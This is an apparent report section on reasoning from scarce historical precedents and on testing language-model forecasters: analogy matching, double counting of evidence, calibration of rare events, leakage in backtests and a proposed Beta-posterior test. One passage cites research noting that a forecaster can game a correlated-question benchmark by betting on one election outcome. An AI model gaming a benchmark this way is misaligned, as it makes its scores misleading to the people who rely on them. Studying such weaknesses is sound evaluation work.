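| Taiwan's border checks, 2019–20 | SARS | An unexplained pneumonia had appeared in China |

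The last two decisions turned out well, and in both, the cause of the earlier disaster was visibly present again, or might have been. In the other five, that cause was absent, doubtful or different. This suggests following a precedent only when its cause is visibly present now.

The test is sensible but easy to trust too much, because it comes from seven cases whose endings everyone knows. If someone described the seven decisions by ten irrelevant yes-or-no features, each as random as a coin toss, the chance that at least one feature would perfectly separate the two successes from the five failures is about 15%. With fifty features it is about 55%. This test is more credible than most because philosophers had argued for something like it on other grounds. Bartha, for example, required an analogy to state its link.

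It's also easier to apply in hindsight. Critics of the Federal Reserve's bond purchases in 2010 could point to differences from the 1930s just as Ball could point to differences from Korea, and an official who dropped every precedent that someone objected to would have none left. Selection bias is a problem too, because these episodes are famous partly for how they ended, so we can't use them to estimate how often the last crisis misleads governments. The evidence on central bankers is more representative, since it covers more than sixty years of votes, most of them at meetings that aren't famous.

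Judging a decision by its result can be unfair to the people who made it. If the chance of a pandemic in 1976 was between 2% and 20%, one was always unlikely, and its absence is weak evidence that the vaccination programme was a mistake. Spending $137 million was worthwhile if the programme would have prevented at least $6.9 billion of harm in a pandemic, assuming a 2% chance of one, or $685 million, assuming a 20% chance. A severe pandemic could easily have done that much damage, so Ford's choice looks defensible by this measure, before accounting for side effects. Ordering the vaccine and waiting to use it might have been better still, but that depends on how fast the virus would have spread, which nobody knew.

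It is fair to criticize the officials for refusing to state the odds, whatever happened afterwards. When Mathews asked how likely a pandemic was, the answer was "unknown", and he took this to mean that the government had to act. The experts could not score the phrase "strong possibility", and it contained no figure to revise. If they had instead given an estimate of 10%, they could have lowered it during the summer if the virus still hadn't reappeared. Even unrevised, that estimate would have received a Brier score of 0.01 when no pandemic came.

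## How do current AI models use historical cases?

Lyndon Johnson's advisers argued about Munich and Korea partly because they had lived through both. A language model was trained on accounts of thousands of crises, so it will rarely lack a precedent to suggest. It still has to pick the ones that fit, avoid counting the same one several times, and arrive at a sensible probability. Researchers have tested these steps mostly one at a time, on puzzles or invented evidence, and some of the most useful tests used models that are now old.

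### Picking the right story

A minimal test of matching offers two precedents, only one of which fits. In *Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?*, Puranam, Sen and Workiewicz (2025) gave such a test to 199 business students and ran it 60 times on OpenAI's GPT-4. One precedent was the familiar story of weak rays that converge on a tumour. In the other, shipwrecked sailors praised dolphins for nudging them towards land. Dolphins nudge people in every direction, but only the sailors nudged towards land survived to report it.

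In one of the two problems, a factory needed more supplies than either its road or its railway could carry, and the solution was to split the load between several routes, as the rays were split. In the other, a voluntary training course seemed to raise productivity by 23% among those who finished it, but productivity fell by 8% when the company made everyone attend. The trial's results left out employees who had dropped out because they found the course useless, just as the sailors' stories left out those who had drowned.

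Each student read both stories and then tackled one problem. After six minutes the researchers gave a hint, that one of the stories could help, and let the student answer again. They also asked which story the student had used. Recall is how often people said they had used a story when it was the right one. Precision is how often a story was the right one when people said they had used it. After the hint, the results were:

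| | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, ray story | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4, dolphin story | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Students, ray story | 0.67 | 0.26 |
| Students, dolphin story | 0.75 | 0.39 |

In 29 of its 30 runs with the hint, GPT-4's output listed both stories as ones it had used, although the hint mentioned only one. An adviser that accepts every precedent has perfect recall, and its precision equals the share of precedents that are relevant, which here was half. A precision near 0.5 therefore means that GPT-4 barely distinguished relevant precedents from irrelevant ones. Many of its false matches relied on surface similarity, such as the link between the sea in the dolphin story and the factory's location on the coast.

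The students accepted the right story about 33% of the time and the wrong one about 13% of the time, so they did discriminate, but their precision would also drop if there were more bad precedents to reject. Suppose the ministry has records of 20 crises, two of them comparable to the present one. An adviser who accepts all 20 has a precision of 10%. The students' precision would be about 22%, and they would miss two-thirds of the good precedents. Puranam and colleagues suggest that AI should propose analogies and people should screen them. That's sensible, but the people would have to screen much better than these students did. Bank supervisors probably would, since they would have a weekend and the students had only three minutes after the hint.

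GPT-4 was much better at solving the problems than at identifying which story had helped. With the hint, it solved both problems every time, while only 9% of students solved the factory problem and 37% solved the training problem. Without the hint, it never reported using either story, yet its answers to the training problem contained the right idea in 14 of 15 runs. Officials therefore can't assume that the precedents in an AI system's answer produced its recommendation. The tests used the version of GPT-4 available in September 2024, which is several generations behind current models. Newer models may well be better at matching stories to problems, and the same test could easily be run on them.

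### Searching for a crisis that resembles this one

In practice, the ministry's system has to search for precedents itself. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024) built several methods for this in *Past Meets Present*. The simplest turns a description of each event into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then picks the past event whose numbers are closest to those of the current one. Other methods prompt a language model to suggest events from what it learned in training. In the most elaborate, one model proposes five candidates and another either accepts one or sends the list back for revision, while the software checks on Wikipedia that each event happened.

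To compare the methods, the researchers needed a score for how good an analogy is. They had GPT-4 summarise each event under four headings (topic, background, process and result) and then calculated

score = Σ w × A × max(0.35 − L, 0)

where the sum runs over the four headings. A is GPT-4's rating, from 1 to 4, of how similar the two events are in the abstract, and L is the overlap between the words of the two summaries. The weight w is 0.5 for topic, 1 for background, 2 for process and 2 for result. The researchers chose these weights because they agreed best with human rankings of analogies for 20 well-known events, which is a small set from which to fit four weights and a threshold.

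By this score, the elaborate method did best with GPT-3.5, which was already an old model at the time. It averaged 4.18 on the well-known events, compared with 3.67 for the simplest method. On 160 events with no standard analogy, it averaged 3.93, compared with 3.64.

A ministry dealing with a live crisis cannot yet know its result, which accounts for 36% of the total weight (2 of 5.5). The process, which accounts for another 36%, is only partly known. Li and colleagues explain the idea with the match between COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza pandemic, both of which caused great loss of life. In January 2020, nobody could have entered that result for COVID-19.

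If a system guesses how the present run will end, the search will be worse than if it leaves the result blank. A system that assumes the run will spread will favour past runs that spread, and the official will see a list of precedents that all point to contagion. The list would look like evidence but would only repeat the guess. An archive that records only runs that spread has the same fault, but here the system would introduce it. A safer search would use only what was known at the same stage of each earlier crisis, and would hide the endings until the list was final.

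The L term, meant to encourage creative comparisons, also causes problems because it favors analogies that share few words. An analogy with the top rating of 4 and a word overlap of 0.30 scores 0.2 before weighting, while one with a rating of 2 and an overlap of 0.10 scores 0.5. Two runs in the same country, under the same regulator and insurance law, would share many words and lose points for it. The ministry wants the closest case, even a dull one, so this penalty works against its purpose, though it may be fine for a history lesson.

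### One crisis in a thousand documents

Most AI systems that look things up retrieve documents rather than historical episodes, so the first fifty search results might all be about one famous bank run. The model then has to identify them as accounts of a single case.

Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, gave models 160 words from a single document, either as one record or as four 40-word records with the same words in the same order. In four small open models, splitting the text raised the probability given to the answer it supported by 10 to 33 percentage points. The opposite mistake, merging passages from four separate sources into one record, lowered the probability by 9 to 32 points.

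Some of this seems to come from the extra headings and labels in four records. When both versions had the same number of slots and the same length, the effects shrank to between 0.6 and 13 points, though all 16 were still in the expected direction. The larger figures may be more relevant to the ministry, since real documents have their own headings.

Splitting doesn't affect every model in the same direction. In a further test, the researchers wrote several differently worded texts from one advertising brief for an invented product. Splitting these texts raised their influence in three models, by 10 to 27 points, but lowered it by 4 points in the fourth. Anyone who wants to correct for double counting should therefore measure it in the model they use.

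Current large models can do much better, at least when the prompt states how the reports are related. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models a yes-or-no question and six reports on it, three from each of two sources. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. The correlation between reports from the same source ranged from 0 (independent errors) to 1 (copies). The prompt stated all of this, so every question had one correct probability.

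At a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports from one source are worth 1.70 independent ones (the survey formula for correlated cases gives 1.88). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol both gave them a weight of 1.70. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave them 2.64, and when the three reports were copies, it gave them 2.9 instead of 1. Starting from even odds, a weight of 2.9 leads to an answer of about 86% when the correct answer is 65%. GPT-6 Luna, another small model, stayed too close to the prior whatever the reports contained. Both small models ran with extended reasoning switched off, which may explain the gap between them and the larger models better than size does.

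Shao and colleagues tried to correct overcounting by telling models to count each source once. This made the two best models worse unless the reports were copies. Three independent reports that agree should raise a 50% probability to 86%, but a model that counts only the first will stop at 65%. The instruction helped Haiku when the reports were copies and hurt it by about as much when they were independent. A note warning against both overcounting and undercounting made very little difference on average.

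In a real crisis, nobody knows how correlated a governor's memoirs and the official inquiry are, and the wording of the documents may not reveal it. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that if the same words could have come from one source or from several, no method that looks only at the words can always tell which.

Suppose only two earlier runs are comparable with the ministry's, a famous one that spread and an obscure one that didn't. With a uniform prior, one case out of two gives a 50% chance that the ministry's run will spread. If the search returns fifty documents about the famous run and one about the obscure run, and the system treats every document as a case, the estimate becomes 51/53, or 96%. Language models don't do this calculation explicitly, but the experiments suggest that many of them would also give the famous run too much weight.

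The model should therefore receive the documents in groups, one for each episode. But the right grouping depends on the question. The fifty documents are one case of contagion, but if the official asks why the famous run spread, the payment records and a depositor's diary may be separate pieces of evidence, and treating them as one would lose information. Grouping also doesn't correct the imbalance in the model's training data, which presumably also contained far more text about the famous run than about the other episodes.

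### Does a model know that two cases are few?

Psychologists have long known that people pay too little attention to sample size. Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, put three classic questions on this to language models, 100 times each. In the best known, a large hospital has about 45 births a day and a small one about 15, and the models must say which has more days when over 60% of the babies are boys. The small hospital does, with roughly 55 such days a year compared with 25 at the large one, because small samples stray further from the average. Another question applies the same principle to the average height of 25 or 100 men.

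In the third, two urns contain the same mixture of red and green beads. You may draw 9 beads from an urn of 10 or 15 from an urn of 100, putting each bead back before the next draw, and then guess the majority colour. The 15 draws are better, whatever the size of the urn. If 60% of the beads are red, 15 draws point to the right colour about 79% of the time and 9 draws about 73% of the time. People are tempted by the 9 draws because they seem to cover nearly the whole urn.

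GPT-4 answered the first two questions correctly in every run but always got the third wrong. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all three correctly in every run, while Llama 3 70B always failed the question about heights. These models date from 2023 and 2024. The questions are much older and may have been in the training data, so correct answers could come partly from memorization.

A model that passes one such test may still fail another. Claude 3 Opus never gave the rational answer to a base-rate question about a person drawn from a group of either 70 engineers and 30 lawyers or 30 engineers and 70 lawyers. In a forecasting task, models saw 40 past values of a random series and had to predict the next ones. The smaller models expected the latest movements to last longer than they would, much as central bankers did with the inflation they had lived through. The larger models' forecasts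 were close to correct.

All of these tasks include the numbers, but the ministry's question leaves out sample size, so the system has to detect that its record consists of two cases. A model could answer the hospital question correctly and then, in the next conversation, give a 95% chance of contagion based on two runs.

### Sixty per cent confident, ten per cent right

A test in mathematics gives some idea of how accurately a recent model estimates its chances of success when it has little evidence. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra on geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics. They told it to name 100 conjectures that were still open, choosing only ones it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then tried to settle them. The researchers removed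 problems that someone had already solved or that had no clear answer, which left 87. The model's average stated chance of success was 62%, but it solved nine, or 10%.

The model solved nine of the 87 open problems, which is a considerable achievement, but its forecasts were poor. Their Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by saying 50% every time. The forecasts were still useful for ranking. Given a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, there is a 71% chance that the model had given the solved one the higher probability. It solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more, and five of the other 70.

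The model kept only problems that it rated highly, but that selection doesn't explain the result. If 60% forecasts come true 60% of the time, discarding all the forecasts below 50% doesn't change that. However, we don't know how accurate its forecasts would have been for problems it rated as hard. The nine successes also weren't independent, since five of them came from two groups of closely linked problems.

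The request may have caused some of the errors. The researchers asked for 100 problems with at least a 50% chance, and the model supplied 100, whether or not that many existed. An official who asks for "the five most relevant precedents" may get five for the same reason, even if only one is relevant. It would be better to ask how many relevant precedents there are and to say that "none" is an acceptable answer.

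The 50-point gap shouldn't be carried over to the ministry's problem, because estimating your own chances of resolving a conjecture is different from judging whether a bank run will spread. But Khaitan and colleagues report that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible outline of a proof for a complete one, and a plausible story about how contagion would happen could inflate a forecast in much the same way.

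### A war with one recent precedent

In *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) examined how models reason about a real crisis with little precedent, the war that began with American and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026. They chose eleven moments in the first days of the conflict, including the eve of the strikes, gave several models the news published up to each one, and asked what would happen next. The models' training had ended before the war, so their training data couldn't have included the outcome.

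The obvious precedent was June 2025, when the United States and Israel struck Iran, Iran responded with restraint, and the fighting ended after twelve days. When the researchers asked whether the new strikes would grow into a broader campaign, several models did not extrapolate from 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash both argued that Iran's leaders had already survived one attack and would now be less cautious. The war did widen, and nine countries were involved within days.

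Li, Li and Zhou describe this as overcoming historical bias. The models did better than the officials who stuck to Korea as their precedent in 1965, but this is weak evidence of good reasoning about precedents. The same precedent could easily have supported the opposite argument, because leaders who had survived one attack by holding back might have decided to hold back again. The researchers also reached their conclusion by reading the responses and picking out patterns. A stronger test would be to give a model the same news with every mention of the 2025 war removed, or with a different ending to that war, and compare the resulting probabilities. If they hardly changed, the precedent had little influence, however much the response discussed it.

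The models also relied on history more loosely. GPT-5.4, for example, wrote that Iran's doctrine "historically favors calibrated, politically framed retaliation." This is a claim about a reference class, but GPT-5.4 didn't list the cases, count them or indicate how often Iran had acted differently.

Double counting was an easy mistake to make because the researchers deliberately kept articles from different outlets about the same event, to imitate what a forecaster would see. The pool grew from 158 articles to 1,787 in about a week. On whether Britain would join the war, Gemini gave a much higher probability than the other models and cited loud demands from opposition politicians. GPT-5.4 and Claude gave more weight to Britain's absence from the first strikes and its lack of warships in the Gulf. Heavy coverage of those demands might explain Gemini's answer, but the study wasn't designed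 to test that.

### Eighteen quiet turns

In a simulated crisis the whole record is available, so it's easier to see what a forecast is based on. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play each other in 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers. Every turn, each model assessed its rival, predicted the rival's next move, and chose a public signal and an actual move. The moves ranged from surrender (−95 points) to all-out nuclear war (1,000 points).

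The models predicted their rivals mainly from their earlier behavior in the game, which worked well in games without a deadline. Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average. Deadlines made earlier behavior a less reliable guide. GPT-5.2 was so restrained in the open-ended games that it lost all of them, but it won 75% of its games when a fixed final turn would make a losing position permanent.

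In one of those games, GPT-5.2 threatened stronger action than it took for 18 turns. Gemini noted the "consistent pattern" and predicted a large conventional attack. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 chose a broad nuclear campaign instead, and the game's rule for random accidents then turned it into all-out nuclear war. In another game, Claude was close to victory and took an unfulfilled nuclear threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve was weakening. Claude lost when GPT-5.2 escalated just before the deadline.

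The eighteen turns all came from one opponent in one game, before its incentives changed, so they were worth very few independent cases as evidence about the final turns. Gemini could have inferred from the rules that a player about to lose permanently has little reason to hold back. In another game, it wrote that its rival's repeated false threats might hide a real attack, but then predicted no attack. A model can evidently describe a danger in its answer without taking account of it in its forecast.

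Two features of the design make the result less general. The games with deadlines also had different storylines, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. And the simulation made recent moves more prominent in the models' memory than older ones, which would encourage any player to extrapolate.

In the forecasts Payne quotes, the models rely on the rival's record and general ideas about credibility, not on named crises such as Cuba in 1962. This may be only because the game involved fictional states. But together with the war study, it suggests that current models don't stick to a famous analogy as Khong found Johnson's advisers did. Their more common fault here was treating a short run of recent behaviour as a settled rule.

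### Can a better prompt fix this?

The easiest remedy for a model that overlooks base rates is to mention them in the prompt. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 38 prompts on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and found that most made almost no difference to accuracy. Prompts that mentioned base rates helped slightly, while prompts that encouraged Bayesian reasoning made forecasts noticeably worse.

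It makes sense that reminders to use base rates help only slightly, because they don't specify which reference class to use. The harm from Bayesian prompts is more surprising, since the arithmetic is correct. Perhaps the models invented a likelihood ratio for each piece of news and multiplied the ratios as if the news items were independent, which would be another form of double counting, but this is a guess. If so, it would be safer to have the model propose the cases and an ordinary program do the calculation, so that an official could see and change the prior.

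Bini and colleagues also found that telling a model to act as a rational investor reduced its irrational answers only a little. Adding a detailed procedure for making rational choices didn't help. These results, like those for the count-once instruction, suggest testing any prompt on the particular model and task before relying on it.

### How good are AI forecasters now?

AI forecasting has improved quickly. It is usually measured with ForecastBench, an ongoing contest in which models and people forecast events that haven't happened yet. When the contest began in 2024, expert human forecasters were well ahead. In October 2025 its organisers, the Forecasting Research Institute, reported that superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, still led by a modest margin. Their Brier score was 0.081, compared with 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5 (lower is better).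 The institute projected that models would match superforecasters in about November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. If the trend has held, the best models should now be roughly as good as superforecasters on such questions, though the projection could be off by a year or so.

Most questions of this kind differ from the ministry's. Many concern prices, temperatures and other series with years of regular data, so a model can calculate a base rate without deciding which cases are comparable. A model could match the superforecasters' average score on several hundred such questions and still treat fifty articles about one bank run as fifty bank runs. That error would barely affect its average score, because so few of the questions would depend on only one or two precedents.

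## How can calibration be tested on events that rarely happen?

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI models had probably matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, four months earlier than it had projected. Lee, Merrill and colleagues cite that result in *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), but add that rare events in the real world are too few to show how well a model forecasts them. A finance ministry therefore needs another way to check whether it can trust a system's estimate of a 5% chance of a banking crisis.

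### Twenty forecasts at 5%

Suppose the system gives a 5% chance to each of twenty independent events, and none happens. If the true rate was 5%, that result had a 36% chance (0.95²⁰). If it was 15%, the result had a 4% chance (0.85²⁰). So the twenty forecasts are decent evidence against 15%, but they do little to rule out 10%, which would produce the same result 12% of the time. A test needs about 170 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of detecting a system that forecasts 5% when the true rate is 10%, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm.

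A single crisis gives the ministry even less information. A crisis after a 5% forecast triples the odds that the right figure was 15% rather than 5%. An official who had favored the 5% figure by nine to one would still favor it by three to one. A year without a crisis lowers the odds that 15% was right by only about a tenth.

Solar storms show how hard it is to judge a rare-event estimate from two cases. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), the geophysicist Jeffrey Love said that the great magnetic storms of 1859 and 1921 appear to be 500-year events. At that rate, the chance of two or more in the 163 years to 2022 is about 4%, which would count against the estimate if 1859 were an arbitrary starting date. If people start the record there because of that year's storm, only the 1921 storm tests the estimate, and the chance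 of at least one more storm after 1859 is 28%.

### Who gets checked after a crisis

Most people check whether anyone predicted a crisis only after one has happened. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes how this gives forecasters an incentive to exaggerate, since they lose nothing in years without a crisis and get credit when one occurs.

Suppose crises occur in 5% of years. An accurate forecaster always gives a 5% chance of crisis, and an alarmist always gives 90%. In crisis years alone, the alarmist's Brier score is 0.01 and the accurate forecaster's is 0.90 (lower is better). Over all years, the alarmist scores 0.77 and the accurate forecaster 0.05. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) concludes that scoring every available case is arguably the only remedy. It also describes a study of the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists, in which those who did best on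 extreme outcomes tended to do worse overall. A ministry should therefore log every forecast when the system makes it, including routine ones.

### What a good average can hide

The usual summary of calibration is the expected calibration error. You sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the share of its events that happened. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by how many forecasts each bin holds:

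ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |f_b − o_b|

Here n_b is the number of forecasts in bin b, N is the total number of forecasts, f_b is the bin's average forecast, and o_b is the share of the bin's events that happened.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 forecasts are at 5% and fill the lowest bin. Twenty concern financial crises, and five of those crises happen. The other 180 concern everyday matters, and five of those events happen too. Ten events out of 200 is exactly 5%, so the bin shows no gap between forecast and observed frequency, even though the crises happened 25% of the time and the everyday events about 3%.

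Giving the crises their own bin would hardly change the expected calibration error, because a gap of 20 points on 2% of the questions adds only 0.4 points. The ministry would have to look at the crisis bin separately, where chance alone can produce a noticeable gap. Twenty perfectly calibrated forecasts at 5% will show a gap of 3.6 points on average.

A more useful forecast can have worse calibration. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals. Giving each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated. Giving 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and about 0.5% to each of the rest earns a better Brier score. But this second forecast is less well calibrated, because 20% of the cardinals given a 10% chance (one of the five) became pope.

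A different weakness of average Brier scores is that they can rank a forecaster with no skill on rare events above one who predicts them perfectly. Paleka and colleagues calculate scores for 50 questions with a 50% base rate and 50 with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but learns nothing about the others averages about 0.125. One who has no skill on the rare events but does somewhat better than chance on the others averages about 0.10, which ranks higher because lower Brier scores are better.

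The logarithmic score, which Lee and colleagues use for rare events, gives those events more weight than the Brier score does. Forecasting 0.1% when the true chance is 5% adds about as much to the Brier score, on average, as forecasting 55% when the true chance is 50%. The logarithmic score penalizes the first error nearly thirty times as much as the second. This weighting is closer to what the ministry cares about, though no scoring rule makes up for having too few outcomes.

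### Widening the ranges

Conformal prediction corrects a system's ranges using its past errors. You take cases with known answers, measure how far each answer lay from the system's estimate, and find a distance that covers about 95% of them. Ranges that extend that far on either side of each new estimate will contain the truth at least 95% of the time on average, provided the new cases are exchangeable with the old ones. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models for population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The models' 95% ranges contained the truth only 9% to 44% of the time. A conformal correction brought that figure close to 95% for most models. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, so newer ones may do better without correction.

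The guarantee holds on average across all cases, so it can fail for a particular kind of case. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports a skin-image classifier that met its overall target but covered harmless moles too often and melanomas too seldom. A ministry's ranges could likewise be right 95% of the time and miss every crisis. The ministry could ask for a separate guarantee for crises, but according to *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026), a kind of case with too few examples gets a set that includes every possible answer. A 95% guarantee needs at least 19 examples, and two bank runs can support a guarantee of 67% at most. Even with 19 examples, there is about a one in seven chance that the ranges will cover less than 90% of new cases.

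### Borrowing questions from other fields

If the ministry doesn't have enough crises to test the system on, it can group questions by how many precedents they have. One group might hold every question with two or fewer comparable cases, whether it concerns a bank run, a volcano or an untried law. Hundreds of such questions could resolve in a year, and the ministry could then check whether events the system gives a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time when precedents are scarce.

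Pooling forecasts from different fields can test how well a system generally reasons from few precedents, but it doesn't show whether the system is calibrated in a particular field. A system could understate the danger from bank failures, overstate the danger from volcanoes and still look well calibrated overall. Someone also has to decide which events count as precedents, which brings back the problem of choosing a reference class.

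The questions aren't independent, either, because one election or pandemic can settle many of them at once. With a correlation of only 0.05 between questions, 200 of them provide about as much information as 18 independent ones. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster can exploit this by treating one outcome of an upcoming election as certain and answering the other questions to match. If the guess is right, that forecaster will probably beat a more honest one. They also found that half of the questions in an early version of ForecastBench came from a single database of armed conflicts, so a large pool of questions may be less varied than it looks.

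### Backtests and leakage

In a backtest, the system forecasts past crises as though they hadn't happened yet. The outcomes are already known, so the forecasts can be scored immediately. The problem is leakage, where the model has access to the outcome it is supposed to forecast. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes leakage through the training data from leakage through information supplied with the question.

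A model's training data can leak the outcome of a past event almost completely. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes giving Llama-3.3-70B only Kodak's name, its stock ticker and the date 29 July 2020, when the shares jumped. The model put the probability of a rise at 99.99%. Stated training cutoffs don't reliably prevent this leakage, because they may not cover material that developers add later.

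Search tools also leak information from after the cutoff date. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and restricted the results to dates before December 2018, the city's virology institute featured prominently, although it became world-famous only with COVID-19. The choice of question can reveal the answer too. If the question of whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100 already had an answer in 2025, that answer had to be "no", because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published set and 10% of those in another had answers that could be deduced this way.

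Instructions don't reliably fix the problem. *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?* (2025) cites evidence that models still use hindsight when a prompt tells them not to. A more thorough remedy is to train models only on text from before the event. *DatedGPT* (2026) trains a separate model from scratch for each of several successive years, using about 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) per model. But leading models train on far more text than that, so a good result from a dated model is weak evidence about the system the ministry would use.

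Leakage is probably worst for famous crises, because so much has been written about them. The ministry can easily adapt the Kodak check by giving the model only the bank's name and the date, asking whether the run spread, and dropping the case if its answer suggests that the outcome was in its training data. Obscure runs from old supervisory files are more likely to survive this check, but there would still be few of them.

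### Nearer events and matching answers

The ministry could also test the system on quantities that change every week, such as deposits at regional banks. At the National Academies workshop, Madhav Marathe of the University of Virginia said that his group's four-week epidemic forecasts had been reasonably accurate, except when cases suddenly rose. The ministry most needs to foresee sudden changes, but a system that always misses them can still score well if it is tested over hundreds of calm weeks.

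Models that forecast accurately at short range may not do so at longer range. Lee and colleagues used 28 models to forecast historical measles cases in American states. Outcomes should exceed a well-calibrated 75th percentile no more than a quarter of the time, but in forecasts made 20 weeks ahead, they exceeded the predicted 75th percentile 82% of the time.

Checking a system's estimates for consistency requires no outcomes. Suppose the system estimates a 30% chance that other banks hold the same bad bonds, an 80% chance of contagion if they do and a 10% chance if they don't. The overall chance of contagion must then be 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 31%. If its direct estimate is 60%, at least one of these estimates is wrong, and the official can find this out before Monday. A direct estimate of 31% would show only that the estimates are consistent, and all of them could still be badly wrong.

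### Worlds that can run a thousand times

A simulation can repeat the same crisis as many times as needed. Lee and colleagues paused simulated cities in an open-source version of the game SimCity and ran each one forward 1,000 times with different random numbers. If a disaster struck in 15 of the runs, its true probability was about 1.5%. They could then compare a model's forecast with that probability rather than only with a single outcome.

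On 940 questions about rare events, the true probability averaged 1.5%, but the average forecasts of the 24 models ranged from 5% to 30%. The more capable models overestimated by less. This is the opposite of the error in the twenty-forecast example, and it would be expensive for the ministry. The £10 billion guarantee described earlier was worth its price only if the chance of contagion was above 20%, so a system that turns 1.5% into 30% would recommend it for almost any worried bank.

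The size of the bias depended on how the researchers asked, and they ran most models at the lowest reasoning setting available. The models also saw only a written report on each city, while the true probabilities came from the simulator's full state. Still, always answering 5% would have scored better than every model. That answer benefits from knowing that all the events were rare, but 8 of the 24 models also scored worse than a plain base rate from other cities, which doesn't use that knowledge.

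### A test with 0, 1, 2, 10 and 50 cases

None of these methods isolates how a forecast changes as precedents become scarce. A controlled test could, but nobody appears to have run one in full, so the test described here is a proposal.

1. Invent a country and draw a rate p at which its bank runs spread, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. Tell the model how p was drawn, but not its value.
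2. Use p to generate 0, 1, 2, 10 or 50 past runs, and describe them to the model.
3. Ask for the probability that the next run will spread, and for a range that has a 90% chance of containing p.
4. Compare both answers with the exact posterior, which the Beta formula supplies.
5. Repeat this a thousand times for each number of cases, with a new p each time.

For some typical records, the correct answers are:

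| Past runs | Spread | Correct estimate | Correct 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 5% to 95% |
| 1 | 1 | 67% | 22% to 97% |
| 2 | 2 | 75% | 37% to 98% |
| 10 | 7 | 67% | 44% to 86% |
| 50 | 35 | 69% | 58% to 79% |

A thousand trials with two cases each would measure, to within about two percentage points, how often the ranges contain p, which no archive of real crises could do. If the ranges are about as wide for two cases as for fifty, the system isn't taking the number of precedents into account.

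A model that recognises a textbook problem might just apply the formula, so later rounds should look less like one. The tester could hide the runs in long narratives without stating how many there are, or spread one run over several documents. A system that fails such a test shouldn't advise on a real crisis. Passing wouldn't prove much about how it would perform in one, because nobody would know how p was drawn or whether the runs share the same p.

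*BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) provides parts of the test. It showed seven open models up to 100 coin flips and compared their predictions with the exact average. The smaller models stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often moved too far towards 0 or 100%. The models were already old, and the study didn't ask them for ranges.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, measured how much new evidence changes a model's estimate. They gave a model 8 to 64 coin tosses, then 16 new ones, and used the change in its estimate to calculate how many tosses' weight it had given the earlier record. Across nine open models, a record of 64 tosses had the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when written out one by one, and 9 to 151 when summarised as a count. The smallest models gave a summary about the same weight, a few dozen tosses, whether it reported 8 or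 64.

When three of the open models reasoned in writing first, they wrote down the counts and gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon also came close to 64. These results are encouraging for the ministry if its system counts the precedents before it answers. But the ministry has only two precedents, a quarter as many cases as eight tosses, and it is always clear what counts as a coin toss.

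### How many cases is a model's knowledge worth?

A model given no precedents still has what it learned in training. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) proposes measuring that knowledge by its equivalent sample size, which is the smallest number of real cases an ordinary statistical method would need to learn from to predict as accurately as the model.

They tested GPT-4 on an American household survey released after the model's training cutoff. GPT-4 received a description of each person, including age, job, education and family, and predicted one missing fact. The researchers then trained two standard methods on larger and larger samples until GPT-4 no longer had a clear lead. With 95% confidence, its knowledge was worth at least:

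| Predicted fact | Minimum equivalent sample size |
|---|---|
| Owning a home | 590 to 676 people |
| Drinking | 41 to 59 people |
| Hourly wage | 17 to 20 people |
| Smoking | 1 person |

The two figures in each range come from the two methods. For smoking, there was no evidence that GPT-4 had any useful information. *OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a related test covering salaries, company finance and health, found that models' initial estimates were about as informative as five real samples.

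A figure like this for bank runs would tell the ministry how much two precedents should matter. Suppose the model's estimate before it sees any precedents is 30%. If its knowledge is worth 20 cases, two runs that spread should raise the estimate to 36%. If it is worth one case, they should raise it to 77%. (This treats the measure as a number of imaginary cases in the Beta formula, which is only roughly right.)

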